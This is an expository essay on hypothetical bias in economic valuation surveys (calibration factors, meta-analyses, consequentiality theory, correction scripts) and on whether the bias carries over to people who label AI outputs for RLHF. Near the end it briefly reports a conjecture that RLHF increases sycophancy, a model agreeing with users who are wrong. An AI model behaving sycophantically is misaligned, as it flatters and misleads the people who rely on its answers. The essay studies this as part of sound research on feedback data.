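# Hypothetical Bias and Human Feedback on AI Outputs

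## What hypothetical bias is and how large it has been found to be

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say or choose when nothing depends on their answer and what they choose when the consequences are real. Economists have measured it since the 1970s, mostly by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they, or similar people, actually pay. Companies that train AI systems also collect judgments from people who will never be affected by the results, and whether those judgments show the same bias remains an open question.

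Developers use those judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer or rate highly. A rater, usually paid, reads two or more of a model's outputs for the same request and picks the best one or scores each. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such judgments to predict which outputs raters would favour. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A rater who compares answers about a tax return or a rash is not the person who has to file the return or who has the rash.

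### Definitions and a typical test

In economics, willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain a good, and willingness to accept is the least they would take as compensation for losing it or going without it. Purchases give some evidence of what bread is worth to people, but a clean coastline has no market price. For goods like this, researchers can use contingent valuation, which surveys people about what they would pay. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), a review for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, described the usual form. Respondents read about a programme that would, for example, make an oil spill less likely. The interviewer then asks for the most they would pay, tries a series of prices, or has them vote yes or no on a single price in an imaginary referendum.

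Researchers can check such answers only in cases where people can also pay. Arrow and colleagues cited a 1991 study by Duffield and Patterson of two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. People in one sample said what they would give to a conservation group to keep the water flowing, while people in a parallel sample could give money on the spot. More people offered to contribute when they didn't have to pay, but the amounts they named were similar to what real donors gave.

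Economists usually summarize such a comparison with a calibration factor, the hypothetical value divided by the real value. If one group says it would pay $30 on average and a matching group actually pays $10, the factor is 3. A factor of 1 means no bias. The ratio compares group averages, so a factor of 3 does not mean that each respondent tripled the price they would really pay. In Montana, the gap came largely from a difference in how many people said yes. The ratio also treats the cash payment as the true value, and Murphy, Allen and colleagues state this assumption openly in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). Carson and Groves object to the concept of hypothetical bias itself, arguing that many survey questions are not hypothetical to the people who answer them.

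### Why the size of the gap mattered

The ratio became a legal matter in the United States. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the government to write rules for assessing the damage from oil spills. Some of that damage does not show up in any market, because people who will never visit a stretch of coast may still value its existence. A federal appeals court had accepted this kind of value in damage claims in 1989, provided that someone could measure it reliably, and surveys were the only method available. Large sums depended on the survey answers. If the average household says it would pay $30 to prevent a spill, the total across 100 million households, the panel's round figure for the country, is $3 billion. If the calibration factor is 3, the real figure is $1 billion.

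Researchers used the method for more than oil spills. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* lists the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska, air quality at the Grand Canyon and the operation of the Glen Canyon dam among its notable uses. Agencies also considered using it in cost-benefit analysis of regulations. The Department of the Interior suggested in a Federal Register notice (1994) that surveys for this purpose might not need to be as precise as surveys used in lawsuits.

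The panel, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, accepted contingent valuation with conditions. It expected surveys to overstate willingness to pay for both private and public goods, so it told survey designers to choose methods that tend to give lower estimates, such as asking respondents to vote at a stated price instead of naming a sum. The panel concluded that if a survey followed its guidelines, a court could rely on the result as "the starting point" for deciding how much the polluter owed. It gave no correction factor, writing that "no automatic or mechanical calibration of responses seems to be possible", although Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in the working paper that preceded their published article, mistakenly credited it with advice to divide survey values by two. The rule that the agency proposed a year later did include a calibration requirement.

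### List and Gallet's factor of three

The economists John List and Craig Gallet produced the best-known estimate of the gap in 2001 by pooling 29 experimental studies that compared hypothetical with real values. The studies yielded 58 calibration factors, and on average people overstated their values by a factor of about three.

List and Gallet also looked for features of a study that go with a larger or smaller ratio. They expected familiarity to help. People buy things more often than they name a price for giving something up, and they have more practice in valuing a private good, such as a box of strawberries, than a public one, such as a river. In a regression, they related the natural logarithm of the calibration factor (CF) to eleven yes-or-no variables. Where a study reported a range of ratios, they ran the analysis with its lowest, middle and highest value. With the middle values,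 the fitted equation, as Murphy and colleagues reproduced it, is:

$$\ln(\text{CF}) = 1.98 - 0.32\,\text{Lab} - 0.65\,\text{WTP} - 0.64\,\text{Private} - 0.01\,\text{Within} + \text{elicitation terms}$$

Each variable equals 1 if the study has the feature and 0 if it does not. *Lab* marks a laboratory experiment, *WTP* a study of willingness to pay rather than willingness to accept, and *Private* a private good. *Within* marks a design in which the same people give both the hypothetical and the real value. The elicitation terms compare each of seven ways of eliciting a value with a Vickrey auction. The highest bidder in a Vickrey auction wins but pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can do better than to bid what the good is worth to them.

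Because the left side is a logarithm, a coefficient of −0.65 multiplies the ratio by about 0.52. Studies of willingness to pay therefore had roughly half the ratio of studies of willingness to accept, other features being equal. Private goods had roughly half the ratio of public goods. First-price sealed bids, in which the winner pays their own bid, had a coefficient of −1.70, which cuts the ratio by more than 80 percent. The willingness-to-pay effect was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the private-good and first-price effects were significant at the 5 percent level. The laboratory and within-group terms showed no clear effect.

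The equation is evidence against using a ratio of three for every study. For a laboratory study of willingness to pay for a private good, with a Vickrey auction and separate groups, it gives 1.98 − 0.32 − 0.65 − 0.64 = 0.37, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.45.

### What the re-analysis changed

Murphy and colleagues checked List and Gallet's data against the original studies and found several problems. Sixteen observations appeared to contain coding errors, and they could not find two others in the papers. Some ratios were inverted, with the real value divided by the hypothetical one, and one study of a pond was counted twice. List and Gallet had also coded three of the four comparisons in Bohm's 1972 experiment, the start of this literature, as within-group although they compared separate groups. Correcting these problems changed the coefficients but not the pattern.

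Removing two observations changed the coefficient on willingness to pay from −0.61 to +0.10, with a standard error of 0.33. Both observations came from a 1987 study by Brookshire and Coursey and measured willingness to accept, with ratios of 28.20 and 25.79. Only six other observations in the corrected data measured willingness to accept, and their average ratio was at least 17 times smaller than either of these. The original finding therefore depended on one study, which had also used different methods for the two kinds of value, an open question for the hypothetical ones and an auction designed to reveal true demand for the real ones. Murphy and colleagues concluded that eight observations are too few to settle whether hypothetical bias differs between paying and accepting.

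The result for private goods held in every version of this exercise. The result for first-price bids kept some statistical significance, but it depended on a single observation, so the effect of the auction format cannot be separated from the effects of that experiment's other features.

For their own meta-analysis, Murphy and colleagues began with 59 studies and kept only those that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same procedure for the hypothetical and the real value. That left 28 studies and 83 ratios. The mean ratio was 2.60, close to List and Gallet's figure, and the median was 1.35.

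The same set of data can yield both numbers. If five studies found ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 8.0, for example, the median would be 1.35 and the mean 2.63. Four of the five ratios are well below the mean because the 8.0 raises it. Without the 8.0, the mean would be 1.29.

The real data have the same shape. The ten largest ratios averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Seventy percent were below 2, and the largest was 25.08. An earlier review by Harrison and Rutström, which Murphy and colleagues cite, found overstatement in 34 of 39 comparisons, with a mean of about 300 percent and a median nearer 67 percent. People in the typical study overstate by about a third, so "a factor of three" describes it poorly. The large ratios are still a problem for anyone who relies on a single survey, because Murphy and colleagues could find no pattern that would let a researcher predict which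 surveys will greatly overstate.

The best predictor they found was the size of the stated sum. Their simplest equation gives a ratio of 1.84 for a hypothetical value of $7.18, the median in the data, and 2.59 for $26.55, the mean. Part of this relationship may result from how the ratio is calculated, since the hypothetical value is its numerator and any chance overstatement raises both.

### Later estimates, and the design findings that did not last

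Later reviews drew on far more studies. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131. On average, people said they would pay almost twice what they actually paid, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), an Ohio State University account of the work. Hu cautioned there that even this could be too low, because the "real" spending also takes place in experiments, where participants sometimes know they are being watched. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) analysed 462 observations from 87 studies and found a mean ratio of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. Excluding observations that used a technique to reduce the bias, the mean was 2.52 and the median 1.58.

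The gap looks smaller still for ordinary consumer products. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average gap of 21 percent across 77 studies. They too found a larger gap for more expensive products, which is some independent evidence that the gap grows with the sum involved.

| Meta-analysis | Studies (observations) | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Gap for private goods, compared with public |
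|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet, 2001 | 29 (58) | about 3 | – | smaller |
| Little and Berrens, 2004 | 53 (85) | – | – | no clear difference |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2005 | 28 (83) | 2.60 | 1.35 | depends on the model |
| Foster and Burrows, 2017 | 78 (432) | – | – | larger |
| Penn and Hu, 2018 | 131 (908) | almost 2 | – | smaller |
| Atozou and colleagues, 2020 | 87 (462) | 2.11 | 1.41 | no clear difference |
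| Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020 | 77 (115) | 1.21 | – | private goods only |

The last column shows whether later analyses reproduced List and Gallet's most robust design finding, the effect of the type of good. Little and Berrens found no clear effect, but they modelled the chance that a study reports a statistically significant gap, not the size of the gap. Foster and Burrows found the opposite effect, Penn and Hu found the same effect as List and Gallet, and Atozou and colleagues found no effect in either direction.

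According to Atozou and colleagues' summary, Penn and Hu's data reverse the earlier result on payment and acceptance, with studies of willingness to accept showing significantly less bias than studies of willingness to pay. Penn and Hu also found that, contrary to their reputation, auctions reduce the gap little compared with a referendum question.

Some of Murphy and colleagues' own results have also failed to hold. They found more bias among students, but most of those students also answered in groups, so the two effects were hard to separate. Neither Penn and Hu nor Atozou and colleagues found a significant effect of using students. Murphy and colleagues had also left out many studies because the hypothetical and real values came from different procedures. Atozou and colleagues tested whether using the same procedure matters and found no significant difference.

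Atozou and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to statistical methods. One study often contributes several similar observations, and a regression that treats them as independent understates the uncertainty in its coefficients. Murphy and colleagues raised a more basic problem: no theory of hypothetical bias existed to determine which variables belong in the regression. Both points are fair, and they make the findings on design much weaker than the finding that a gap exists.

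Estimates of the size of hypothetical bias conflict less than their range implies. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, gives the range of meta-analytic estimates as 35 to 200 percent, but the lower figure is Murphy and colleagues' median and the upper one corresponds to List and Gallet's mean. In papers that report both statistics, the mean ratio of hypothetical to real values is between 2 and 3 and the median is near 1.4.

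### Where the gap is small or absent

These figures all concern prices. The evidence is more mixed in economics experiments on patience, risk and reasoning. Fitzgerald summarises a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth that included 36 studies with both a hypothetical and a real condition. In 26 of them, hypothetical stakes shifted the average or typical value of at least one outcome.

Time preferences are one area where recent work finds no gap. A typical question offers a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The answers yield a discount rate, which measures how much less a person values money they have to wait for. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova found no significant difference in average discount rates between experiments with real and hypothetical money. In a 2023 experiment, Brañas-Garza and colleagues also found no significant difference in either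 the average or the spread of the answers.

Studies of choices under risk conflict on whether hypothetical and real choices differ. A common test presents a list of paired lotteries, one safer and one riskier in each pair, and counts how often a person takes the safer one. In 2021 Brañas-Garza and colleagues applied an equivalence test to that count and ruled out any difference larger than a margin fixed beforehand. A nonsignificant result on an ordinary test would not have been enough to show this, because the study may simply have had too few participants. Hackethal and colleagues also found no significant difference in the number of risky choices, but Harrison and colleagues had reported a gap in 2005 in an experiment that also used lists of choices.

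One plausible reason for the contrast with valuation is that a survey about a coastline encourages generous answers. Arrow and colleagues noted that respondents can name a large sum to make a point without having to pay it, and that they may feel pressure to give an interviewer the "good" answer. Neither incentive applies much to a choice between $100 today and $110 next month.

Reasoning tests differ from both because they have correct answers. The cognitive reflection test consists of short puzzles in which the first answer to come to mind is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5 cents. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei found no significant difference in scores between people who were paid for correct answers and people who were not.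 Fitzgerald points readers to a 2023 paper by Yechiam and Zeif for another view.

Stakes can affect a score on a reasoning test only through effort. A person who would pay $10 can say $30 without having to pay it, but a dollar's reward does not help a person who cannot see why the ball costs 5 cents. If scores stay the same with and without payment, then either people were already trying or trying harder did not help. The same reasoning would apply to a rater who checks a sum or looks for a bug in code. That task has no equivalent of an inflated price, so the remaining worry is carelessness. Evidence from economics gives some reason for that worry. Smith and Walker reviewed 31 studies in 1993 and, as Fitzgerald reports, found in nearly all of them that real stakes brought answers closer to the values that theory predicted. A test of a few puzzles may also hold a person's attention better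 than the two-hundredth comparison of a working day. The result on reasoning tests gives no guidance when a rater has to say which of two poems is better, because that question has no answer key.

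## When a survey answer has consequences for the person who gives it

The previous section compared hypothetical choices with real ones. Richard Carson and Theodore Groves, economists at the University of California, San Diego, think this draws the line in the wrong place. A household that answers a government survey about a new reservoir pays nothing that day, but it may expect its answer to affect next year's water bill. In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (2007), Carson and Groves used standard economic theory to work out how a rational person would answer such a survey, and found that the response depends on what the person believes it will do.

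A question is consequential if respondents believe that their answer may influence a decision they care about, even if the influence is small or uncertain. It is inconsequential if they believe that their answer will influence nothing, for example because an experimenter has announced that no one will pay for or receive the good. It is also inconsequential if the answer may influence only a decision they do not care about, such as the colour of the buses in a city they will never visit.

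Economic theory predicts a choice by comparing how well off each option would leave a person. In both of these cases, yes and no leave the respondent equally well off, so the theory doesn't predict which answer they will give. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004) argue in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* that we can't assume such people will tell the truth just because they gain nothing by lying, since they gain nothing by telling the truth either. A careful answer, a guess and a polite answer all bring the same result. The theory gives no reason to expect overstatement in particular, so it neither predicts nor rules out List and Gallet's threefold average.

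### Four conditions for a truthful answer

A consequential question can still reward a false answer. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, draw four conditions from Carson and Groves's work. Together they are sufficient to make a single yes-or-no question incentive compatible, which means that no one can do better than by answering truthfully:

1. The participants care about the outcome.
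2. The authority can enforce payment by the voters.
3. The question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project.
4. A larger share of yes votes never lowers the probability that the project goes ahead, and at least sometimes raises it.

If payment were voluntary, a person could vote yes, enjoy the project and let others pay. If the vote offered three options, a person whose favourite had no chance might do better by voting for their second choice. The vote must also not affect other decisions. In an example from Carson and colleagues, a voter who prefers a proposed school budget to the current one may still vote against it, hoping the school district will propose a smaller increase.

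The proof is short. Hold everyone else's votes fixed and consider one person. Let $U_1$ be that person's utility if the project goes ahead and they pay for it, and $U_0$ their utility if nothing changes. Let $P(V)$ be the probability that the project goes ahead when they cast vote $V$. Their expected utility is $P(V)\,U_1 + (1 - P(V))\,U_0$. If $T$ is the truthful vote and $F$ the false one, switching from $T$ to $F$ changes expected utility by

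$$\Delta EU = [P(F) - P(T)]\,(U_1 - U_0)$$

If the person prefers the project, $U_1 - U_0$ is positive and the false vote is no. By the fourth condition, a no vote cannot raise the project's chances, so the first factor is zero or negative, and so is the product. If the person prefers no project, $U_1 - U_0$ is negative and the false vote is yes. A yes vote cannot lower the project's chances, so the first factor is zero or positive, and the product is again zero or negative. A false vote therefore never helps the person, however the others vote.

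For example, if a row of trees is worth $40 to someone and would cost them $25, and their vote changes the chance of getting the trees by one percentage point, a false no costs them 0.01 × $15, or 15 cents on average. The formula also gives a cost of zero for both kinds of inconsequential question, because the first factor is zero when the vote has no influence and the second is zero when the person does not care about the outcome.

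These factors depend on what the voter believes. Vossler and colleagues point out that a voter who is certain the others already form a majority sees no chance of affecting the result, and so has no incentive to vote truthfully, even if that belief is wrong.

### Does a small chance of influence suffice?

According to the formula, a smaller influence reduces the expected loss from a false vote but does not change which vote is best, so a 20 percent chance that a vote counts should produce the same answers as certainty. Carson and colleagues tested this at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona, in 2001. Each group voted on whether everyone in the room would pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the game that gave the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. the world record for consecutive appearances. If a majority said yes, the roll of a die decided whether the vote was binding, with a probability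 that differed between groups.

Two further versions were designed to break the link between voting yes and paying. If the vote passed but turned out not to be binding, everyone got the stub for free.

| Chance that a successful vote is binding | Yes votes (participants) | Yes votes when the stub is otherwise free (participants) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45.8% (96) | – |
| 80% | 41.3% (46) | 58.2% (55) |
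| 50% | 48.1% (52) | – |
| 20% | 44.0% (50) | 71.4% (49) |
| 0% | 60.3% (58) | – |

The four groups whose votes might count did not differ significantly from one another, but when pooled they differed significantly from the group whose votes could not count. Answers in that last group also had more unexplained variation. Most groups had only about 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between, say, votes with a 20 percent and an 80 percent chance of counting.

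The free stubs had the effect the theory predicts. With a 20 percent chance of having to pay $10, a successful vote guaranteed a stub at an average price of $2, so a yes vote no longer meant that the stub was worth $10 to the voter. Carson and colleagues use this result to explain an earlier experiment by Cummings and Taylor, in which the share of yes votes did change with the probability that the vote was binding. Participants in Atlanta had voted on paying for information booklets for poor people in New Mexico, and they may have thought someone else would pay if they did not. That explanation is plausible, but Carson and colleagues did not test it on the original participants.

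### The Quebec tree-planting experiment

In 2009, Vossler and colleagues ran an experiment in Quebec City that more closely resembled an environmental survey. They recruited 220 people through mailing lists at Laval University and a food research institute there. Each person voted yes or no on twelve projects to plant trees on farmland, either along a stream or as a windbreak beside a road. The projects varied in length (300, 600 or 1,000 metres), width (one or three rows of trees) and cost to the voter (C$10, C$25, C$50 or C$75).

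A series of votes needs stricter conditions than a single vote. At most one project can go ahead, and each vote must affect only the project it is about. The researchers varied how clearly the rules met these conditions and whether anyone had to pay:

- **Independent lottery (58 people).** A die picked one of the twelve projects, which then went ahead with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. If it did, everyone paid.
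- **Pooled lottery (55 people).** Each vote put a coloured chip in a bag, and a single draw picked a project or no project. The odds were the same, but participants could less easily see that the votes were independent.
- **Unknown rule (52 people).** Participants knew that their votes could lead to a real planting and a real payment, but learned the rule only after voting.
- **Stated preference (55 people).** No one paid and no votes led directly to a planting.

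The researchers told all four groups that they would share the results with policymakers. The stated-preference group, like respondents to an ordinary government survey, therefore had some reason to think someone would read their answers.

The three paying groups, whose votes led to three actual plantings, gave statistically indistinguishable values. The stated-preference group gave higher values. For a windbreak 600 metres long and three rows wide, the average was C$45.05 in the independent lottery and C$59.63 in the stated-preference group, a calibration factor of 1.32.

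After the votes, the researchers asked participants how much they thought public authorities would take their choices into account, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). In the stated-preference group, people who expected more influence stated lower values. Someone who answered "very weakly" would pay about C$9.70 for each additional 100 metres of trees, according to the fitted equation, and someone who answered "moderately" would pay about C$5.50. The figure in the independent lottery was C$3.90. When the researchers excluded everyone who thought their influence was weak or less, the stated values no longer differed significantly from those of any paying group.

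That last comparison rests on only 30 people, so it is weak evidence that the values were equal. The steady decline in stated values as expected influence rises is better evidence. But the researchers did not assign beliefs about influence at random, and people who trust the authorities to listen may differ in other ways from people who do not. The survey also never said how the government would collect the money for a wider planting policy, so the condition of enforced payment may not have been met. Vossler and colleagues think a compulsory charge might have brought the stated values even closer to the real ones, and they warn that the result may not hold for a hotly debated topic.

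### The case against the concept

A comparison from Rhode Island is closer to the ideal case of a single vote with enforced payment. Researchers surveyed residents about a water supply project, with the survey serving as advice to policymakers, and the community later held a binding referendum at $250, one of the prices in the survey. At that price, 48 percent were in favour in the survey and 46 percent in the referendum, a difference well within chance. Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, call this 2006 study by Johnston the cleanest recent comparison with the situation their theory describes. Because the referendum was a single vote at one price, the study cannot show whether the survey was as accurate at $100 or $500.

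Carson and Groves use such results to argue that hypothetical bias is a mostly ill-defined concept. "Hypothetical" can mean conditional or supposed, and neither meaning implies that an answer has no influence. Yet most laboratory tests compare a real payment with a question whose answer openly has no influence. In their view, these tests are "completely useless" as evidence about consequential questions, so much of the literature that Murphy and colleagues pooled is irrelevant to real surveys.

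They object to many field comparisons for a different reason. When a survey asks about a voluntary donation, respondents have a reason to overstate, because a yes may encourage someone to start a fundraising campaign and they can decide later whether to give. Once the campaign starts, they may give less than the cause is worth to them, hoping that others will pay. Loomis (2014) likewise notes that actual donations may fall short of what people would be willing to pay. Suppose a cleaner river is worth $20 to someone who says $30 and gives $10. The calibration factor, which is the stated amount divided by the donation, is 3, but the person overstated the value by only half. Surveys about new consumer products give respondents a similar reason to say yes, since interest expressed in a survey may bring the product to market without obliging anyone to buy it.

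The theory thus predicts large gaps for donations and new products and small ones for binding votes, and Carson and Groves find this pattern in the evidence. They also cite a large 1996 meta-analysis in which survey values were, if anything, slightly below values inferred from behaviour such as house purchases. Their argument limits how far a laboratory ratio can be applied to a government survey. Their further claim, that most field surveys are consequential because no agency would pay for a survey and then ignore it, is less convincing. Whether a survey is consequential depends on what the respondent believes, and in Quebec 25 of the 55 people in the stated-preference group thought their influence was weak or less, although the researchers had told them that policymakers would see the results.

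### What the critics dispute

Cummings and Harrison objected in 1993 that no theory described how people value things when both the good and the payment are hypothetical. Anyone using contingent valuation had to assume that theories about real purchases and real votes also applied to hypothetical ones, and there was no convincing evidence that they did. Carson and Groves accept that the theory was missing and present their own work as supplying it, but their work does so only for consequential questions.

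A second objection would apply even if every respondent expected to influence policy. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, argued that where no market price exists to check a survey, its answers must at least be consistent with one another. They favoured adding-up tests, in which one group values protecting one place, another values protecting a second place on the understanding that the first is already safe, and a third values protecting both. The first two averages should add up to the third. They knew of no survey that had passed. People often name similar sums for goods of very different size, which economists call the embedding effect.

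Eighteen years later, Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, moved from doubting the method to calling it hopeless. He accepted that hypothetical bias leads to overstatement, but considered embedding harder to solve, because respondents often seem to be "inventing their answers on the fly". His example pairs Prince William Sound, where the Exxon Valdez ran aground, with a fictitious Prince Andrew Sound. If people would pay $30 for each in turn, they should pay $60 for both, but Hausman predicts, without having run the survey, that they would offer hardly more for both than for one. He also complains that defenders blame each failed study on poor design and never on the method, and he would give survey values no weight in public decisions.

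In the same journal issue, Carson (2012) argued the opposite in *Contingent Valuation*, starting from the value people place on wilderness they will never visit. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answered Hausman point by point in *From Hopeless to Curious?* but claimed only that the debate remains open.

Both sides accept that people often state more than they pay when nothing depends on the answer. They disagree about whether respondents have a settled value to report. The proof takes $U_1$ and $U_0$ as given and shows that voting in line with them is never a mistake. Vossler and colleagues acknowledge that this model fits only people who can assign a utility to each policy and to the status quo. If Hausman is right about how respondents arrive at their answers, a chance to influence policy gives them a reason to answer honestly, but they still have no settled value to report.

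The Quebec results are some evidence against the most pessimistic version of his view. Participants would pay more for longer and wider plantings, and those with higher incomes would pay more overall. But each participant saw all twelve projects, which makes it easy to be consistent. An adding-up test is much harder to pass because it uses separate groups.

### Three ways to correct the answers

Most researchers who worry about hypothetical bias have tried to reduce it. Atozou and colleagues found a mean ratio of 1.42 and a median of 1.08 in studies that used some correction, compared with 2.52 and 1.58 for uncorrected answers. In a regression that controls for other features of the studies, a correction lowers the ratio by about 28 percent. They say this confirms earlier findings by Little and Berrens and by Murphy and colleagues.

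The most common correction is a cheap talk script, which Cummings and Taylor introduced in 1999. Before the survey begins, the researcher describes hypothetical bias, suggests why it happens and asks respondents to answer as if the choice were real. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that the scripts lower stated values by about 20 percent on average. That would almost remove a typical overstatement, lowering the ratio of stated to actual value from 1.35 to 1.08, but it would lower a ratio of 2.6 only to about 2.1. The scripts lowered values more when the actual bias was larger, when the survey concerned public goods, and when researchers also reminded respondents of their budgets. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, report that the effect can fade over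 a long series of questions, so some researchers remind respondents at every question that they may choose none of the options.

Carson and Groves doubt that these reductions are improvements. If a question is already incentive compatible, respondents do best to answer truthfully with or without a script. A script which says that other people vote yes in surveys and no in reality may lead respondents to suspect that the good is poor or that others will avoid paying. Their stated values then fall because of that suspicion, not because a bias has been corrected. Carson and Groves prefer milder scripts that only ask respondents whether they can afford the payment. Their doubt applies to much of the evidence, because nearly half of the 56 tests that Haghani and colleagues reviewed had no real choices to compare with. In those tests, a lower value counted as a success on the assumption that the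 uncorrected value was too high.

In a certainty follow-up, the researcher asks respondents after they answer how sure they are, often on a numerical scale, and may then count an unsure yes as a no. In a 1997 study by Champ and colleagues, hypothetical donations exceeded real ones, but the difference was no longer significant among people who were very certain of their yes. Atozou and colleagues found this correction stronger than cheap talk. Their coefficients imply that the certainty correction cuts the ratio by about 47 percent (−0.644) and cheap talk cuts it by about 25 percent (−0.285).

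Part of that strength is mechanical, because changing yes answers to no can only lower the total, and a researcher who chooses a strict enough cutoff can match almost any lower figure. Haghani and colleagues find no consensus on how to use certainty scores in experiments with several options. In one study of flood protection, accounting for uncertainty raised the stated value. In another study, irrelevant information could change how certain people said they were.

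A consequentiality script addresses respondents' incentives by telling them that the results will inform a real decision. Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis linked these scripts to significantly less hypothetical bias. In a 2010 experiment by Barrage and Lee, answers given after such a script were statistically indistinguishable from real choices, while cheap talk removed the bias for only one of the goods tested.

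Results from choice experiments, in which people pick between options with several features, are less consistent. Haghani and colleagues report that the scripts convince more people that their answers matter, but that stated values rose in a study of beef and did not change significantly in one of renewable energy. In a second study of renewable energy, stated values were higher among people who believed more strongly that the survey would affect policy, and lower among those who believed more strongly that they would have to pay. This may explain the first renewable energy result, since a script that strengthens both beliefs could leave the average unchanged.

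## Whether the finding applies to people who rate AI outputs

The evidence so far comes from people who put a value on goods or chose between sums of money. Extending it to raters takes an argument with four premises:

1. Raters do not bear the outcomes of the outputs they approve.
2. Developers want raters' labels, the choices or scores they record, to show what people would choose if they did bear those outcomes.
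3. People choose differently when they have no stake in the result.
4. The difference survives in the data that developers use for training.

If all four premises hold, the reward model learns to give high scores to outputs that people would reject if they had to live with the results. Economists have tested the third premise, mostly on prices, and a few of their experiments bear on the fourth. The rest of the argument extrapolates from those experiments to people who rate AI outputs.

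### What raters stand to gain or lose

The first premise is true of most paid raters. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models. But some applications also ask ordinary users to choose between two answers to their own question, or to rate one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These users will live with the consequences of the answer, although they usually judge it before they know what those consequences are.

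Paid raters meet only some of the four conditions under which a voter does best to answer truthfully. They have influence, since choosing an answer makes similar answers more likely. One label among thousands has little effect, but in Carson and Groves's theory a small influence is enough. It is less clear that raters care about the outcome. A rater with no interest in how a model explains another country's tax rules is no better off for labelling the explanation carefully. Raters also never have to pay for the option they choose, whereas voters pay when a project passes. Finally, a choice between two answers differs from a vote on a single project because the reward model generalises from it, so a label on an answer about a lease can affect answers on other subjects.

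Pay gives raters a different reason to care about their answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a scheme in which a company tests raters on questions with highly certain answers and pays a bonus to those who pass. Suppose a rater prefers answer A but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the company's answer is B. If a match earns $1, choosing B earns 70 cents on average and choosing A earns 30. The test questions resemble ordinary ones, so the same incentive applies throughout the job. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also ties pay to monitored quality, assuming that unmonitored raters would save effort by answering at random.

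When a company monitors raters, their answers have real consequences, but only for their income. Monitoring rewards them for predicting what the company wants, which may differ from what a user would choose.

### What the labels are supposed to show

The second premise depends on why developers use raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

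In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. For example, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences. When they chose raters, they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. The second premise is false here because a label is correct if it matches what the designers would have said, even if the rater would choose something else for themselves. The designers could still make the mistake that the argument describes, since they won't have to live with most of the answers either.

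In the evidence role, raters help designers find something out. If it is a fact, such as whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine, the second premise is also false, because the right dose does not depend on what anyone would choose. But raters can also provide evidence of what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a word in a song offensive. If developers want to know which answers users would choose for themselves, the second premise holds, and a rater with no stake may be a poor guide.

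In the authority role, a representative group settles a question on which reasonable people disagree. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won a disputed election or decline to answer. The group resembles a small legislature, and its decision counts because of who made it. There is no independent correct answer, so the lack of a stake cannot move the group away from one. A representative group would also include some of the people the decision affects, which would also weaken the first premise.

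Coyne recommends choosing a role separately for each quality that developers want to train, such as tone or factual accuracy, but instructions often don't specify a role. OpenAI told its raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. The second premise may therefore hold for only some of the labels in a dataset.

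### Whether real choices are the right standard

A choice with real stakes is not always the best guide, even when developers want to know what users prefer. The calibration factor is based on the assumption that the real payment is the true value, which is harder to defend for advice. A person who has just received a bad diagnosis may prefer a comforting answer to an accurate one because the diagnosis is theirs. A landlord who asks how to keep a tenant's deposit has a stake in the answer, but so does the tenant, who is not part of the conversation. Courts exclude jurors who would gain from a verdict, and for the same reason a rater with nothing to gain may judge these two cases more fairly than the person asking.

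In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make a related conjecture about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They expect training to produce more sycophancy when the people who write the questions also label the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, but they did not test this. Lambert lists the same issue as an open question and credits the researcher John Schulman with raising it.

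This objection narrows the argument but doesn't refute it. The user is usually the main person affected by a recipe or a holiday plan, so what they would choose for themselves is a sensible standard. Having no stake also doesn't make a rater impartial or well informed, since a tired rater may pick the longer answer to save time.

### Judgments of fact and judgments of value

Whether having nothing at stake changes a rater's label depends on what the rater is judging. If two answers disagree about whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, a stake could help only by making the rater try harder. The same was true of the reasoning tests, where payment made no significant difference. Raters do make factual mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that crowd workers checked facts inconsistently and that experts were more diligent, but this difference does not show that either group would have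 done better with something to lose.

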